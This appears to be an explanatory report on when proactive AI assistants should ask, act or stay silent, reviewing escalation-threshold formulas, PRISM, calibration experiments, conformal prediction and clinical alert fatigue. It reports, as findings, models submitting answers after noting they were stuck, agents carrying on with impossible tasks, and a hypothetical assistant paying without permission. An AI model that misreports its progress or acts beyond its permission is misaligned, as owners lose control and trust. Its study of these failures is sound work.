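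A correct decision costs nothing in their model. A wrong one has an error cost, and an escalation has a labour cost, which covers the person's time and effort. If the agent is right with probability *p*, carrying out the decision costs (1 − *p*) × error cost on average. It should escalate when the labour cost is smaller than that, which gives

escalation threshold = 1 − labour cost / error cost.

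If the penalty for an error is four times the penalty for a question, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If it is twice as large, the threshold is 50%, and if it is 100 times as large, the threshold is 99%. The same formula gives the upper threshold in the invitation example, where the penalties were 0.2 for the question and 4 for the error, a ratio of 20 that puts the threshold at 95%.

The formula also applies to staying silent, with "this email needs nobody" as the model's prediction. The earlier assistant, which is well calibrated but gives all 200 emails the same 99%, asks about every email if missing one that matters is more than 100 times as bad as asking a question, and about none if it is less. Changing how bad each outcome is can't make the assistant pick out the two emails that matter. Its estimates have to differ between the supplier's email and the newsletters.

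DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the threshold for a perfectly calibrated agent, then work out what happens when the agent is miscalibrated. Suppose the agent overestimates its chance of being right by ten points. It still escalates when its estimate falls below 75%, but the true probability at that point is 65%. It therefore goes ahead with decisions that are only 68% likely to be right, at an average cost of 1.28 questions each, when asking would have cost 1. An underconfident agent asks about decisions it should have carried out. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction, and in their experiments most models overestimated their accuracy.

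The formula also assumes that the person always answers, answers in time and is always right, because it counts only their labour against escalating. If the person is asleep at three in the morning, the first two assumptions fail, and the formula should also count whatever happens before they wake. If the person sometimes approves a wrong proposal, asking helps less than the formula assumes.

Finally, the costs have to be known and fixed. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that real costs may be uncertain or depend on the situation. An error about the bank details might take only a phone call to correct, or it might lose the full amount of the next invoice.

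### PRISM's two probabilities

*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that estimates two probabilities: that the user needs help, and that the user would accept an offer of it. It estimates both because a person may need help without wanting it now, or accept help they didn't need. The system offers help only if the probability of acceptance reaches a threshold, which falls as the need becomes more likely.

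They derive the threshold by comparing two expected costs. An offer costs C_FA, the cost of a false alarm, if the user rejects it. Silence costs C_FN, the cost of missed help, if the user needed help and would have accepted it. This gives:

- Expected cost of an offer: (1 − p_accept) × C_FA
- Expected cost of silence: p_accept × p_need × C_FN

PRISM should make the offer when the first cost is no larger than the second, which is the case when

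p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN).

If a false alarm costs 1 and missed help costs 3, the threshold is 1/3.7, or 0.27, when the need is 90% likely, and 1/1.3, or 0.77, when it is 10% likely.

One weakness is that the formula treats an unneeded offer as harmless if the user accepts it. Suppose a user is 10% likely to need a newsletter summary and 80% likely to accept one, which is just above the threshold. The assistant will interrupt to offer it, even though nine times out of ten the user doesn't need it. The formula also multiplies the two probabilities as if they were independent. People probably accept help more readily when they need it, and if so, the formula underestimates the harm of staying silent.

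PRISM also reserves longer reasoning for close calls. A fast pass through the model estimates both probabilities. If the acceptance probability is within 0.1 of the threshold, PRISM runs a second pass with more reasoning. Otherwise it decides at once. In the tests, about 11% of cases went to the slower pass. An inbox assistant has up to half an hour between runs, so some delay is acceptable, but it reads 200 emails a day and would still save money by reasoning at length about only a few.

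### What PRISM's tests found

Fu and colleagues used the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, to train a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to estimate the two probabilities. They then tested it on 233 recorded sequences of people coding, writing and going about daily life. Three language models voted on whether each offer was right. The false-alarm rate they report is the share of offers that were wrong, so it is close to 100% minus precision. F1 combines precision and recall into a single score that is high only if both are high.

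| System | Recall | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier proactive agent (Qwen2-7B) | 100% | 50.22% | 66.47 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 73.79% | 26.67% | 73.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 98.12% | 27.64% | 83.28 |
| Qwen3-8B with PRISM | 98.88% | 22.94% | 86.61 |

The 22.78% reduction in false alarms claimed in the paper's abstract doesn't match these figures, which show a fall from 50.22% to 22.94%, or about 27 percentage points (54% in relative terms). The earlier agent was also built on a different model. Compared with the same model before training, PRISM cut false alarms by less than four percentage points, and its larger gain was in missing far fewer chances to help. When human experts judged the results, PRISM still had a lower false alarm rate than its teacher, at 25.91% against 29.70%.

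In a separate test, adding the slower pass to close calls raised F1 from 83.09 to 88.15, slightly above the 86.79 that PRISM scored when it reasoned at length about every case. But the paper's appendix gives an F1 of 84.44 for what appear to be the same settings, so differences of a few points don't mean much here.

Another experiment raises doubts about the dynamic threshold, which moves with the estimated need. Fu and colleagues tried three decision rules on Qwen3-8B before any training. A fixed threshold of 0.5 had an F1 of 80.74. The dynamic threshold scored 70.29 and produced more false alarms than the fixed one, and a threshold set by the costs alone scored 46.83.

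The paper attributes this to poor calibration. If the need estimate is noisy, a threshold that depends on it varies randomly, while a fixed one does not. This explanation is plausible, and adjusting the trained model's probabilities to fit a separate set of judged examples did lower its false alarms from 25.23% to 22.94%. The paper also says that dynamic thresholds beat fixed ones once the model is trained, but none of its tables shows the trained model with a fixed threshold of 0.5, so the improvement could come largely from the training.

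It is also unclear which formula the experiment used. An appendix defines the gate's threshold as p_need × C_FN / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN), which rises with need. With C_FA = 1 and C_FN = 3, the threshold is 0.73 at 90% need and 0.23 at 10%, so the system would be most reluctant to speak when help was most needed. The mistake comes from an inverted fraction in one line of the proof. According to a footnote, "all reported results" use this version, but the footnote is in a passage about one summary score and may apply only to that score. If the dynamic rule in the experiment also used this version, its defeat is not evidence about how the correct formula would perform.

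A developer could reasonably follow PRISM in judging whether a person needs help separately from whether they would accept it, and in reasoning more about close calls. But there is no good evidence yet that PRISM's moving threshold works better than a fixed one, so anyone building an inbox assistant should try a fixed threshold first.

### Offering help and asking permission

PRISM settles whether the assistant should speak up, but not whether it may act without permission. "Shall I update the supplier's bank details?" is both an offer of help and a request for permission. PRISM could work out whether the offer is worth the owner's time, but even a 99% chance that the owner would say yes does not give the assistant permission to make the change.

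In Tang and colleagues' framework, an assistant can stay silent, ask, assist or act. Assisting means giving information, a suggestion or a draft that the user can reject, while acting changes something outside the conversation. Before comparing expected utilities, the assistant discards any action that the user hasn't given permission for or whose probability of severe loss reaches a set limit.

Some argue that missing permission should be a hard limit, not just a penalty to weigh against the benefits of acting. Suppose a developer subtracts 10 from the utility of any action the owner has not authorised. An assistant that believes a quick payment would win the owner a discount worth 50 will still pay without permission, because the net utility is 40 and not paying is worth 0. A hard limit would require it to ask before paying.

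The framework also includes a record of permissions, with the purpose and expiry date of each, and only verified consent can change the record. The owner's approval of six earlier drafts may be good evidence that they will like the seventh, but it doesn't authorise the assistant to send that draft. The tiers and standing permissions that people write in advance could supply this record. The assistant would then use the cost calculation to choose among the actions the record allows.

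### Why acceptance is a poor target

Training an assistant to get more of its proposals accepted may also increase false alarms, though developers may be tempted to do it because acceptances are easy to count. When Fu and colleagues had PRISM consider only acceptance and treat the need as certain, false alarms rose to 62.5%. They explain that users often accept suggestions that are helpful but badly timed. The comparison is not entirely fair, since treating the need as certain also lowers the threshold to the smallest value the formula allows. But their explanation also counts against their own derivation, which assigns no penalty to an accepted offer, even a badly timed one.

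People may accept a wrong proposal because they haven't checked it. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), simulated users could accept a proposal, reject it or look for more information first. After looking, they rejected 9% to 10% of the proposals from smaller models, compared with 3.7% to 4.6% of those from Claude and GPT-5. The paper interprets this to mean that the extra information more often revealed flaws in the weaker models' proposals. Real users may behave differently, but the same risk applies to the supplier's email. If the owner taps "approve" without checking the new bank details, the assistant's acceptance rate rises even if the email is fraudulent.

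*Proactive Computing* (2026) points out that users may reject a technically correct action because they find it unnecessary, intrusive or badly timed. If the owner dismisses the conference question during a meeting, the reason may be the timing, so the assistant shouldn't conclude that speaking invitations don't matter to the owner.

Silence produces no acceptances or rejections. Tang and colleagues note that a system learns that a suggestion was poor when the user rejects it, but can't observe whether the user needed help when it stays silent. If developers reward only acceptance, the assistant will favour moments when people readily say yes and may overlook people who needed help but never received an offer. In the inbox, it would learn to confirm lunches but get no signal about the supplier.

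Even when an assistant is trying to learn what the user likes, maximising the number of accepted proposals can be the wrong goal. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) shows mathematically that the proposals a user is most likely to accept are not necessarily the ones the assistant would learn most from, and that it should expect the user to reject some of the most informative ones. This doesn't justify pestering people with bad ideas, because each rejected proposal still uses up their attention.

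Users also may not know what they need. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2025), in *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, argue that proactive systems usually assume someone has already identified the goal and everything relevant to it. Such a system can be confident, and even well calibrated, about the wrong question. An assistant may be 99% sure, correctly, that the owner wants the supplier's record kept up to date, but never consider whether the email really came from the supplier. No escalation threshold helps then, because the assistant's estimate doesn't account for doubt about the sender.

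The owner may have the same blind spot. If they have never heard of invoice fraud, they may dismiss warnings about it as fussy. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a warning is needed but only a 20% chance that the owner will accept it. With costs of 1 and 3, PRISM's threshold for acceptance is 0.27, so it stays silent. This is partly reasonable, because a warning that nobody heeds does little good. But the owner might remember the warning when the real supplier complains about a missing payment. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that systems like theirs need hard safety rules to avoid suppressing critical security warnings.

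Kaur and colleagues recommend that the less an assistant understands a situation, the more reversible its actions should be. This is useful advice for managing an inbox, though the assistant can't always tell how little it understands. A developer can partly address this by having the assistant treat unfamiliar senders and unusual requests as poorly understood, however confident the model is.

### Who sets the costs, and who bears them

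Every threshold depends on somebody's judgment of how good or bad each outcome is. Horvitz gave LookOut default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold directly still implies a judgment about outcomes. An owner who lets the assistant act only when it is at least 95% sure has in effect decided that one wrong action is as bad as 20 questions.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) defines utility as the reward from the task minus λ times the attention demanded of the user, where λ is the amount of reward the user would give up to save one unit of attention. By this definition, the user determines λ. In practice, few people could name a value, so most will keep the default chosen by the company that sells the assistant. A company that wants its product to seem useful has a reason to set λ too low, which would make the assistant interrupt too often.

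Changing the costs had a moderate effect in PRISM's tests. When Fu and colleagues raised the cost of a false alarm from a quarter of the cost of missed help to 1.2 times that cost, recall fell from 100% to about 90%, and false alarms fell from 29.59% to 23.17%. But each setting applied to every case. In an inbox, missing the supplier's email may cost thousands of times as much as missing a parcel notice, so the owner needs different costs for different kinds of email more than a well-chosen average. Costs also change over time. Fu and colleagues mention that missed help costs more as a deadline approaches, and that a false alarm matters less when the user is visibly stuck.

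The formulas from Horvitz, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, and Fu and colleagues count only gains and losses to the user, but other people can lose too. If the assistant wrongly accepts the conference invitation, the user has an awkward conversation, which had a cost of 4 in the earlier example, and the organiser has to find a new speaker at short notice. If the organiser's cost is 16, the total cost of the error is 20. With the cost of a question still at 0.2, the threshold for acting alone rises from 95% to 99%.

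The drawback of adding up the harms and benefits to everyone is that enough convenience for the owner can outweigh harm to someone else. The owner's approval isn't always enough either, because the owner can agree to share their own hospital appointment but not a colleague's.

An and colleagues discuss a related problem in homes where several people share an assistant. If the assistant doesn't know what one person wants, it can ask that person. If it knows that two people want different things, asking about preferences again won't help, so it should point out the disagreement, suggest a compromise that is easy to undo, or follow a rule the household has already agreed on. If it doesn't know whom an action will affect, it might hold back until it does. The inbox assistant has this last problem whenever it replies to a mailing list, so it should leave the draft unsent until the owner has checked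 who is on the list.

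## Whether models know when they are likely to be wrong

However carefully someone sets an escalation threshold, it works only if the assistant's estimate of its own reliability is sound.

### Eight models decide whether to ask

Besides deriving the threshold formula, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, two each from the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The models had to predict people's real decisions: whether a hotel guest kept or cancelled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth dataset, of ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, served only as a check.

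Each case took two turns of a conversation. In the first, the model read the case, gave a one-sentence reason and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction again and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person.

In most runs, the case came with an accuracy signal, such as a note that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The figure came from a decision tree, a simple statistical method that sorts cases by their features. Because the signal indicated how reliable a prediction was likely to be, the experiment could measure how readily each model acted at a given accuracy, independently of the model's estimate of its own ability.

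All eight models escalated less as the accuracy in the signal rose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's results to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. The last column below shows how bad an error would have to be for that accuracy to be the correct switch point under the threshold formula.

| Model | Switches from asking to acting at | Correct if one error is as bad as |
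|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 questions |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 questions |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 questions |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 questions |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 questions |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | – |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 questions |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | – |

A switch point over 100% means that the model would escalate most decisions even if the signal promised perfect accuracy.

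The models were not told how serious an error would be in these runs, so no switch point is wrong in itself. But a developer who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get an assistant that asks far less often, even with the same instructions. Model size doesn't reliably predict caution either, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious.

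DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred the models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often they escalated cases without the accuracy signal. For example, if a model escalated 30% of cases without the signal, and also 30% when the signal gave its accuracy as 85%, they took its own estimate to be 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

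This method is indirect, because a model may escalate for reasons other than low confidence. Some models' escalation rates also went up and down as accuracy rose, so one rate can match several accuracies. But the errors were often too large for these problems alone to explain. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments. An inbox assistant could similarly estimate its accuracy about right across 200 emails but be far too confident on the few that involve money.

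### Telling the model what an error costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should escalate when the expected accuracy is below 75% and act when it is above. They counted a decision as correct if it followed this rule.

| Correct decisions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
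| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both changes. With reasoning alone, it predicted more accurately but escalated less often and acted on too many of its predictions. Even in its best result, GPT-5-mini got about one decision in eight wrong, although the prompt contained both the accuracy and the cost ratio and the model only had to combine them.

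Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) solved that problem. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. With 91% accuracy and a ratio of 4, the result is 9% × 4 = 0.36, which is below 1, so the model should act. The trained model made the correct choice almost 100% of the time, even on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

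Without the signal, the figure fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. Training had taught it to use an estimate of its reliability but not to produce one. Even the 84% overstates how well it did, because the test included cost ratios at which the exact accuracy hardly matters. At a ratio of 50, for example, the threshold is 98%, so any of the made-up figures leads the model to escalate. At a ratio of 4, only 48% to 68% of its decisions were correct, compared with 50% for random guessing.

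### Why an inbox has no accuracy signal

An ambient assistant usually isn't told how often assistants handle a given kind of case correctly. An email, for example, doesn't come with a note that assistants handle 91% of such emails correctly. To get that figure, somebody would have to collect similar cases, decide what the right action was in each, and count how often assistants took it.

For meeting confirmations, the owner's corrections could show how often the assistant is right. If the owner has reversed three of the last 100, the software can put "97% correct" into the prompt. But changes to bank details are too rare to give a reliable figure. Any such figure would also be too high because owners correct only the mistakes they notice, so Tuesday's supplier email would count as a success.

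An assistant's stated confidence may not help much in predicting when it will be wrong. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline based only on the number of steps taken. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

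None of the eight models in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment was among the strongest of late 2026. Stronger models may do better, since extra reasoning helped both models tested with it once they were given the costs. But switch points varied so much within model families that a developer would need to measure them again for each new model.

### Updating the estimate during the work

A background run has several steps. To change the supplier's bank details, the assistant reads the email, finds the right record and prepares the edit. If it is 90% likely to get each step right, multiplying the three figures gives a 73% chance that the whole run succeeds, but this estimate can be wrong if an error at one step changes the chance of an error at another.

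Multiplying the chances of success for each step can give the wrong figure for a whole task, because the steps may not be independent. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. Suppose an agent has two steps, each with a 50% chance of success. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the true figure is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. In an inbox task, mistaking a fraudulent email for a genuine one would spoil all the steps at once.

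*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) avoids the multiplication by estimating the chance of final success directly and updating that estimate as the agent works. In this method, called Bayesian self-escalation, a small "junior" model starts the task, and a larger "senior" model takes over if the junior's estimated chance of success falls too low.

The estimate starts at the junior model's usual success rate, say 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. As the model writes, the software records a signal at each step, such as how evenly the model spread its probabilities over the possible next words. If that signal is twice as common in failed answers as in successful ones, the odds halve to 3 to 4, and the estimate drops to 43%. The software uses earlier answers that someone has marked right or wrong to learn how much weight to give each signal, because a model can write a wrong answer without any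 sign of uncertainty.

At the last step, the junior should hand over if its chance of success is below

*q* − escalation cost / error cost,

where *q* is the chance that the senior gets the answer right. If the senior is always right, *q* is 1, and this becomes DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's threshold formula. A less reliable helper lowers the threshold, because asking is worth less. Shaikh's simulation uses *q* = 0.9, an escalation cost of 0.15 and an error cost of 1, so the final threshold is 75%.

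Before the last step, handing over early saves the junior's remaining work, which raises the threshold, but waiting provides more evidence, which lowers it. In the main simulation, the penalty for each further step was only 0.002, so waiting was usually better. The threshold rose slowly from 2% to 8%, then jumped to 75% at the last of the 40 steps. When the penalty was ten times as large, the threshold stayed near 100% for the first half, fell to about 20%, and rose to 30% just before the end. An inbox assistant faces a similar choice when it can ask the owner now or check the calendar first.

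Shaikh also proves a limit on the harm that bad estimates can do:

excess cost ≤ error cost × average gap between the estimated and true probabilities.

If an error is as bad as 100 questions and the model's estimates of its chance of being wrong are off by five percentage points on average, the excess loss is at most the equivalent of five questions per decision. This limit applies when the threshold for handing over is the point where handing over and finishing alone have equal expected losses. At any other threshold, the limit has an extra term.

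Nobody can observe the true probability that an answer is right, so Shaikh recommends reducing the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An assistant can improve this score by learning to tell a supplier's email from newsletters, which calibration alone doesn't require.

Confident mistakes are the main danger. In another simulation, Shaikh made some of the junior's failures look like successes. When 30% of the failures were disguised this way, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The junior also handed over fewer tasks, 37% instead of 47%, even though it needed more help.

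Shaikh's one test with real models used 257 short programming tasks. The junior solved 62.3% of them alone and the senior 80.9%. When the junior handed the senior every task on which its estimate fell below 50%, the pair solved 74.7% and generated about as much text as the junior did alone. But this threshold was fixed, so the test doesn't show whether a changing one works better. The estimate was little better than chance at the start of an answer and only moderately good by the end.

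A stronger model is convenient to consult when the owner is asleep. But the senior model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the junior model got wrong. And a stronger model can't determine from the organiser's email whether the owner wants to speak at the conference.

### KnowNo and conformal prediction

An older method works even when the model's estimates are poor. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, the robot should ask which one they mean.

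KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. In the inbox, it could work like this:

1. The owner labels 400 past emails with the right action for each.
2. The model scores several possible actions for every email, and the software notes the score of the right one.
3. If the owner wants the set to include the right action 85% of the time, the software finds a cut-off that about 85% of those scores reach. Suppose it is 0.2.
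4. For each new email, the software keeps every action that scores at least 0.2. If exactly one remains, the assistant carries it out. If "file it" scores 0.65 and "tell the owner" scores 0.30, both remain, so it asks.

The guarantee still holds with a less reliable model, but more options stay in the set, so the robot asks more often. In the kitchen tasks, Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 met the 85% target but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2. Overall, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with. But in a food-sorting task with a target of only 75%, the robot still asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

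For an inbox, the guarantee applies only to the average over all emails, so even an assistant that never contacted the owner could meet a 99% target. The owner could calibrate the system on important emails alone, but collecting 400 of them at two a day would take 200 days.

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that old and new cases come from the same source, so that their order makes no statistical difference. This assumption can fail if the inbox's owner changes jobs, or if fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary invoices. The software would keep using the old cut-off, and the true success rate could fall well below 85% without warning.

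The guarantee can fail even when the incoming cases stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies models that are calibrated while answering alone but later read other agents' answers before giving their own. Those answers change the models' scores, so the guarantee no longer holds. An inbox assistant might have this problem if it began reading another assistant's notes.

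*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) partly addresses this problem by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new case. On a set of exam questions, this method kept to the promised success rate better than the standard one. But a new kind of fraud may not resemble any of the owner's 400 emails, so the weighting may not help.

Steps within one run aren't exchangeable either, because each depends on what the agent did before. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences of steps. Their guarantee still assumes that new sequences come from the same source as the calibration sequences, and that the person gives the right answer when asked.

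### Three kinds of doubt

All these methods reduce the assistant's uncertainty to a single score or a set of options. But an assistant that nobody has prompted can have three different doubts about the supplier's email:

- Is the fact right? The supplier may not have changed banks at all. The owner doesn't know this either and has to phone to find out.
- Is the action right? Even if the change is genuine, the assistant may have picked the record of another firm with a similar name. More checking, or a stronger model, could reveal this.
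- Does the user want this at all? The owner may not want an assistant to touch payment records, or may want to hear about such emails and deal with them personally. Only the owner can say.

An assistant's high confidence on one point is little evidence that it is right about the others. It may be 99% confident of the conference date and 95% confident that its draft accepts the invitation correctly, but have no basis for judging whether the owner wants to go. Lin and colleagues argue that an assistant should ask the user when a request is ambiguous, but search or hand the decision to someone else when a fact is missing. The assistant can't determine which to do from a single confidence score.

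*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a prompt to separate doubt about the request from doubt about the action. Before each action, the model rates from 0 to 1 how much the user's request leaves open, and separately rates its confidence in the action. If the first rating reaches a set limit, the model must ask the user to clarify. This works less well when the assistant has no specific request to act on. A standing instruction such as "tell me about anything that can't wait" leaves so much open that the assistant might ask about nearly every email.

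The methods cover different doubts:

| Method | Is the fact right? | Is the action right? | Does the user want this at all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's test | No, the case description counts as true | Yes | No |
| Shaikh's running estimate | Only if a wrong fact spoils the final answer | Yes | No |
| KnowNo | No, the description of the scene counts as true | Yes | Only which meaning of an instruction the user intended |
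| Separate ratings in the prompt | No | Yes | Only what a request leaves open |
| PRISM | No | No | Yes, through need and acceptance |

Of the five methods, only PRISM starts without a request from the user, and it doesn't check whether the help it offers would be correct. None of the five checks an incoming claim against an outside source, which the supplier's email requires. A developer could combine PRISM's estimates with one of the other methods, but would still need a rule requiring the owner to check the email's claim by phone.

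### Training models to ask

Models can also be trained to ask, though leading models still had much room to improve in spring 2026. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could recover them only by asking a simulated person the right questions.

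Four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information. When some was missing and they had to ask for it, they solved 5% to 39%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of them on these tasks, found 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant.

OpenAI's models rarely detected that anything was missing and carried on with wrong assumptions. Claude detected gaps more often but didn't always act on them. In 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway.

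In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in coding agents whose tasks had become impossible without outside help. In nearly every run, the agent found enough evidence to show this, yet in about a third it continued until it had used up its allotted steps. This happened far less often when agents had a tool for handing the problem to a person. Making it easy to ask may therefore be part of the remedy, along with improving the model's estimates.

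Trinh and colleagues also trained a model to ask questions, using the mid-sized Qwen3 32B rather than one of the four leading models. The model gained 0.3 points for each relevant question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and earned a further reward based on the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its performance on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests it learned something general about when to ask.

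However, the training may not carry over to an inbox. Every task had something missing, so the model never had to learn when not to ask. The scoring also favors asking any question with more than a 25% chance of being relevant, even without the further reward. An owner who receives 198 unimportant emails a day may want a stricter standard.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) proposes a way to reward the content of a question as well as the decision to ask it. During training, the reward for content depends on how much the user's reply raises the likelihood of the correct answer. For example, "Has the supplier told you about this by phone?" could get a larger reward than "Did you see the supplier's email?", which would get little.

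Anthropic says that it puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing instead of making an assumption. Claude's constitution, a document that Anthropic uses to shape its models' behaviour, also favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed". Anthropic says it is difficult to teach a model to distinguish gaps it can fill by looking something up from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle.

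Anthropic reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, and offers this as evidence that the training has an effect. The evidence is weak because it doesn't compare Claude with and without the training or measure how many of the questions were necessary. It also comes from tasks that users had given Claude, so it can't show whether Claude would contact its user at the right times without being prompted.

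## How many attention requests to make, and when

Suppose better training gives the inbox assistant a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, which means it asks the owner about one in 20 of the emails that don't need them. On an average day, the owner gets 1.9 needed requests and 9.9 needless ones, so the precision is 16%.

| Recall | False alarm rate | Needed requests a day | Needless requests a day | Precision |
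|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1.9 | 9.9 | 16% |
| 100% | 5% | 2.0 | 9.9 | 17% |
| 95% | 1% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 49% |
| 80% | 1% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 45% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1.9 | 0.2 | 91% |

With so few important emails to catch, perfect recall adds only one point of precision, and the false alarm rate matters far more.

An assistant can lower its false alarm rate by asking only when it has stronger evidence, but it will also miss more cases that need attention unless its estimates improve. If a stricter threshold moves it from the first row of the table to the fourth, the owner gets about eight fewer needless requests a day but misses an extra 0.3 important emails. That is 26 fewer needless requests for each extra miss, which is worthwhile if the missed emails are parcel notices but not if they concern bank details.

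The assistant is right much more often when it stays silent about an email than when it asks about one. With the settings in the first row, it stays silent about 188 emails a day and is wrong to do so once every ten days. But an assistant that never asked would do almost as well on this measure, so the measure doesn't help the owner recognise a good assistant.

### What needless alerts do to doctors

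Hospitals have studied needless alerts for decades. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software may warn of an allergy, a bad interaction with another drug, or a dose that is too high. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts.

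The main exception was alerts about serious overdoses. Doctors overrode only about a quarter of them. In one study of allergy alerts, the override rate rose from about 50% to 75% over five years. According to van der Sijs and colleagues, the most important reason for overriding was fatigue from trivial, irrelevant or repeated alerts. In one survey, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding drug interaction alerts without checking them.

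Later studies found similar rates. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates of 46% to 96%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

Doctors are often right to override an alert. The patient may have taken the same combination safely before, or the doctor may plan to monitor its effects. In one study in the 2006 review, independent reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts. The same study found adverse events after 2.5% of overrides, and about a third of these events were preventable. A second study found adverse events after 6% of overrides, but none of these events were judged preventable. A third study found adverse events after 2.3%.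 But in the studies covered by Poly and colleagues' review, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%, and for drug interactions from 0% to 95%.

People can still override many alerts after the unimportant ones are removed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts that remained after such a screening, and doctors and other prescribers overrode 60% of them. Experts judged about a third of a sample of these overrides inappropriate, though the sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often.

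There is less evidence that the number of alerts alone causes fatigue. Van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship between the number of alerts per order and how many of them doctors overrode, although they had few studies to compare. Doctors may be reacting more to how rarely alerts are useful, in which case the precision of an inbox assistant's requests matters even if it sends only a few a day.

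The 2006 review also mentions a proposal to keep override rates below 40%, but notes that its proponents gave no reason for the figure. If the inbox's owner dismissed every needless request and no others, precision would be at least 60%. At 95% recall, the assistant could then send about 1.3 needless requests a day, a false alarm rate of 0.6%.

### Answering less and trusting silence less

Laboratory researchers have studied how reliable an alarm must be to be better than none. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies that compared people working with and without an automated aid. They found that people did better alone when the aid was less than about 70% reliable, according to Schuler (2024) in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, warn that people may keep depending on an aid that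 is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it.

These thresholds don't apply to an inbox. Reliability here means accuracy, and by that measure the assistant with 9.9 needless requests a day is 95% reliable. The events that matter are also much more common in laboratory studies than in real life. In an example from Schuler, 40 of 100 cases are real threats. The alarm detects 80% of them and also goes off in 40% of the harmless cases, so its precision is 57%. If only one case in 100 were a real threat, the same alarm would have a precision of 2%.

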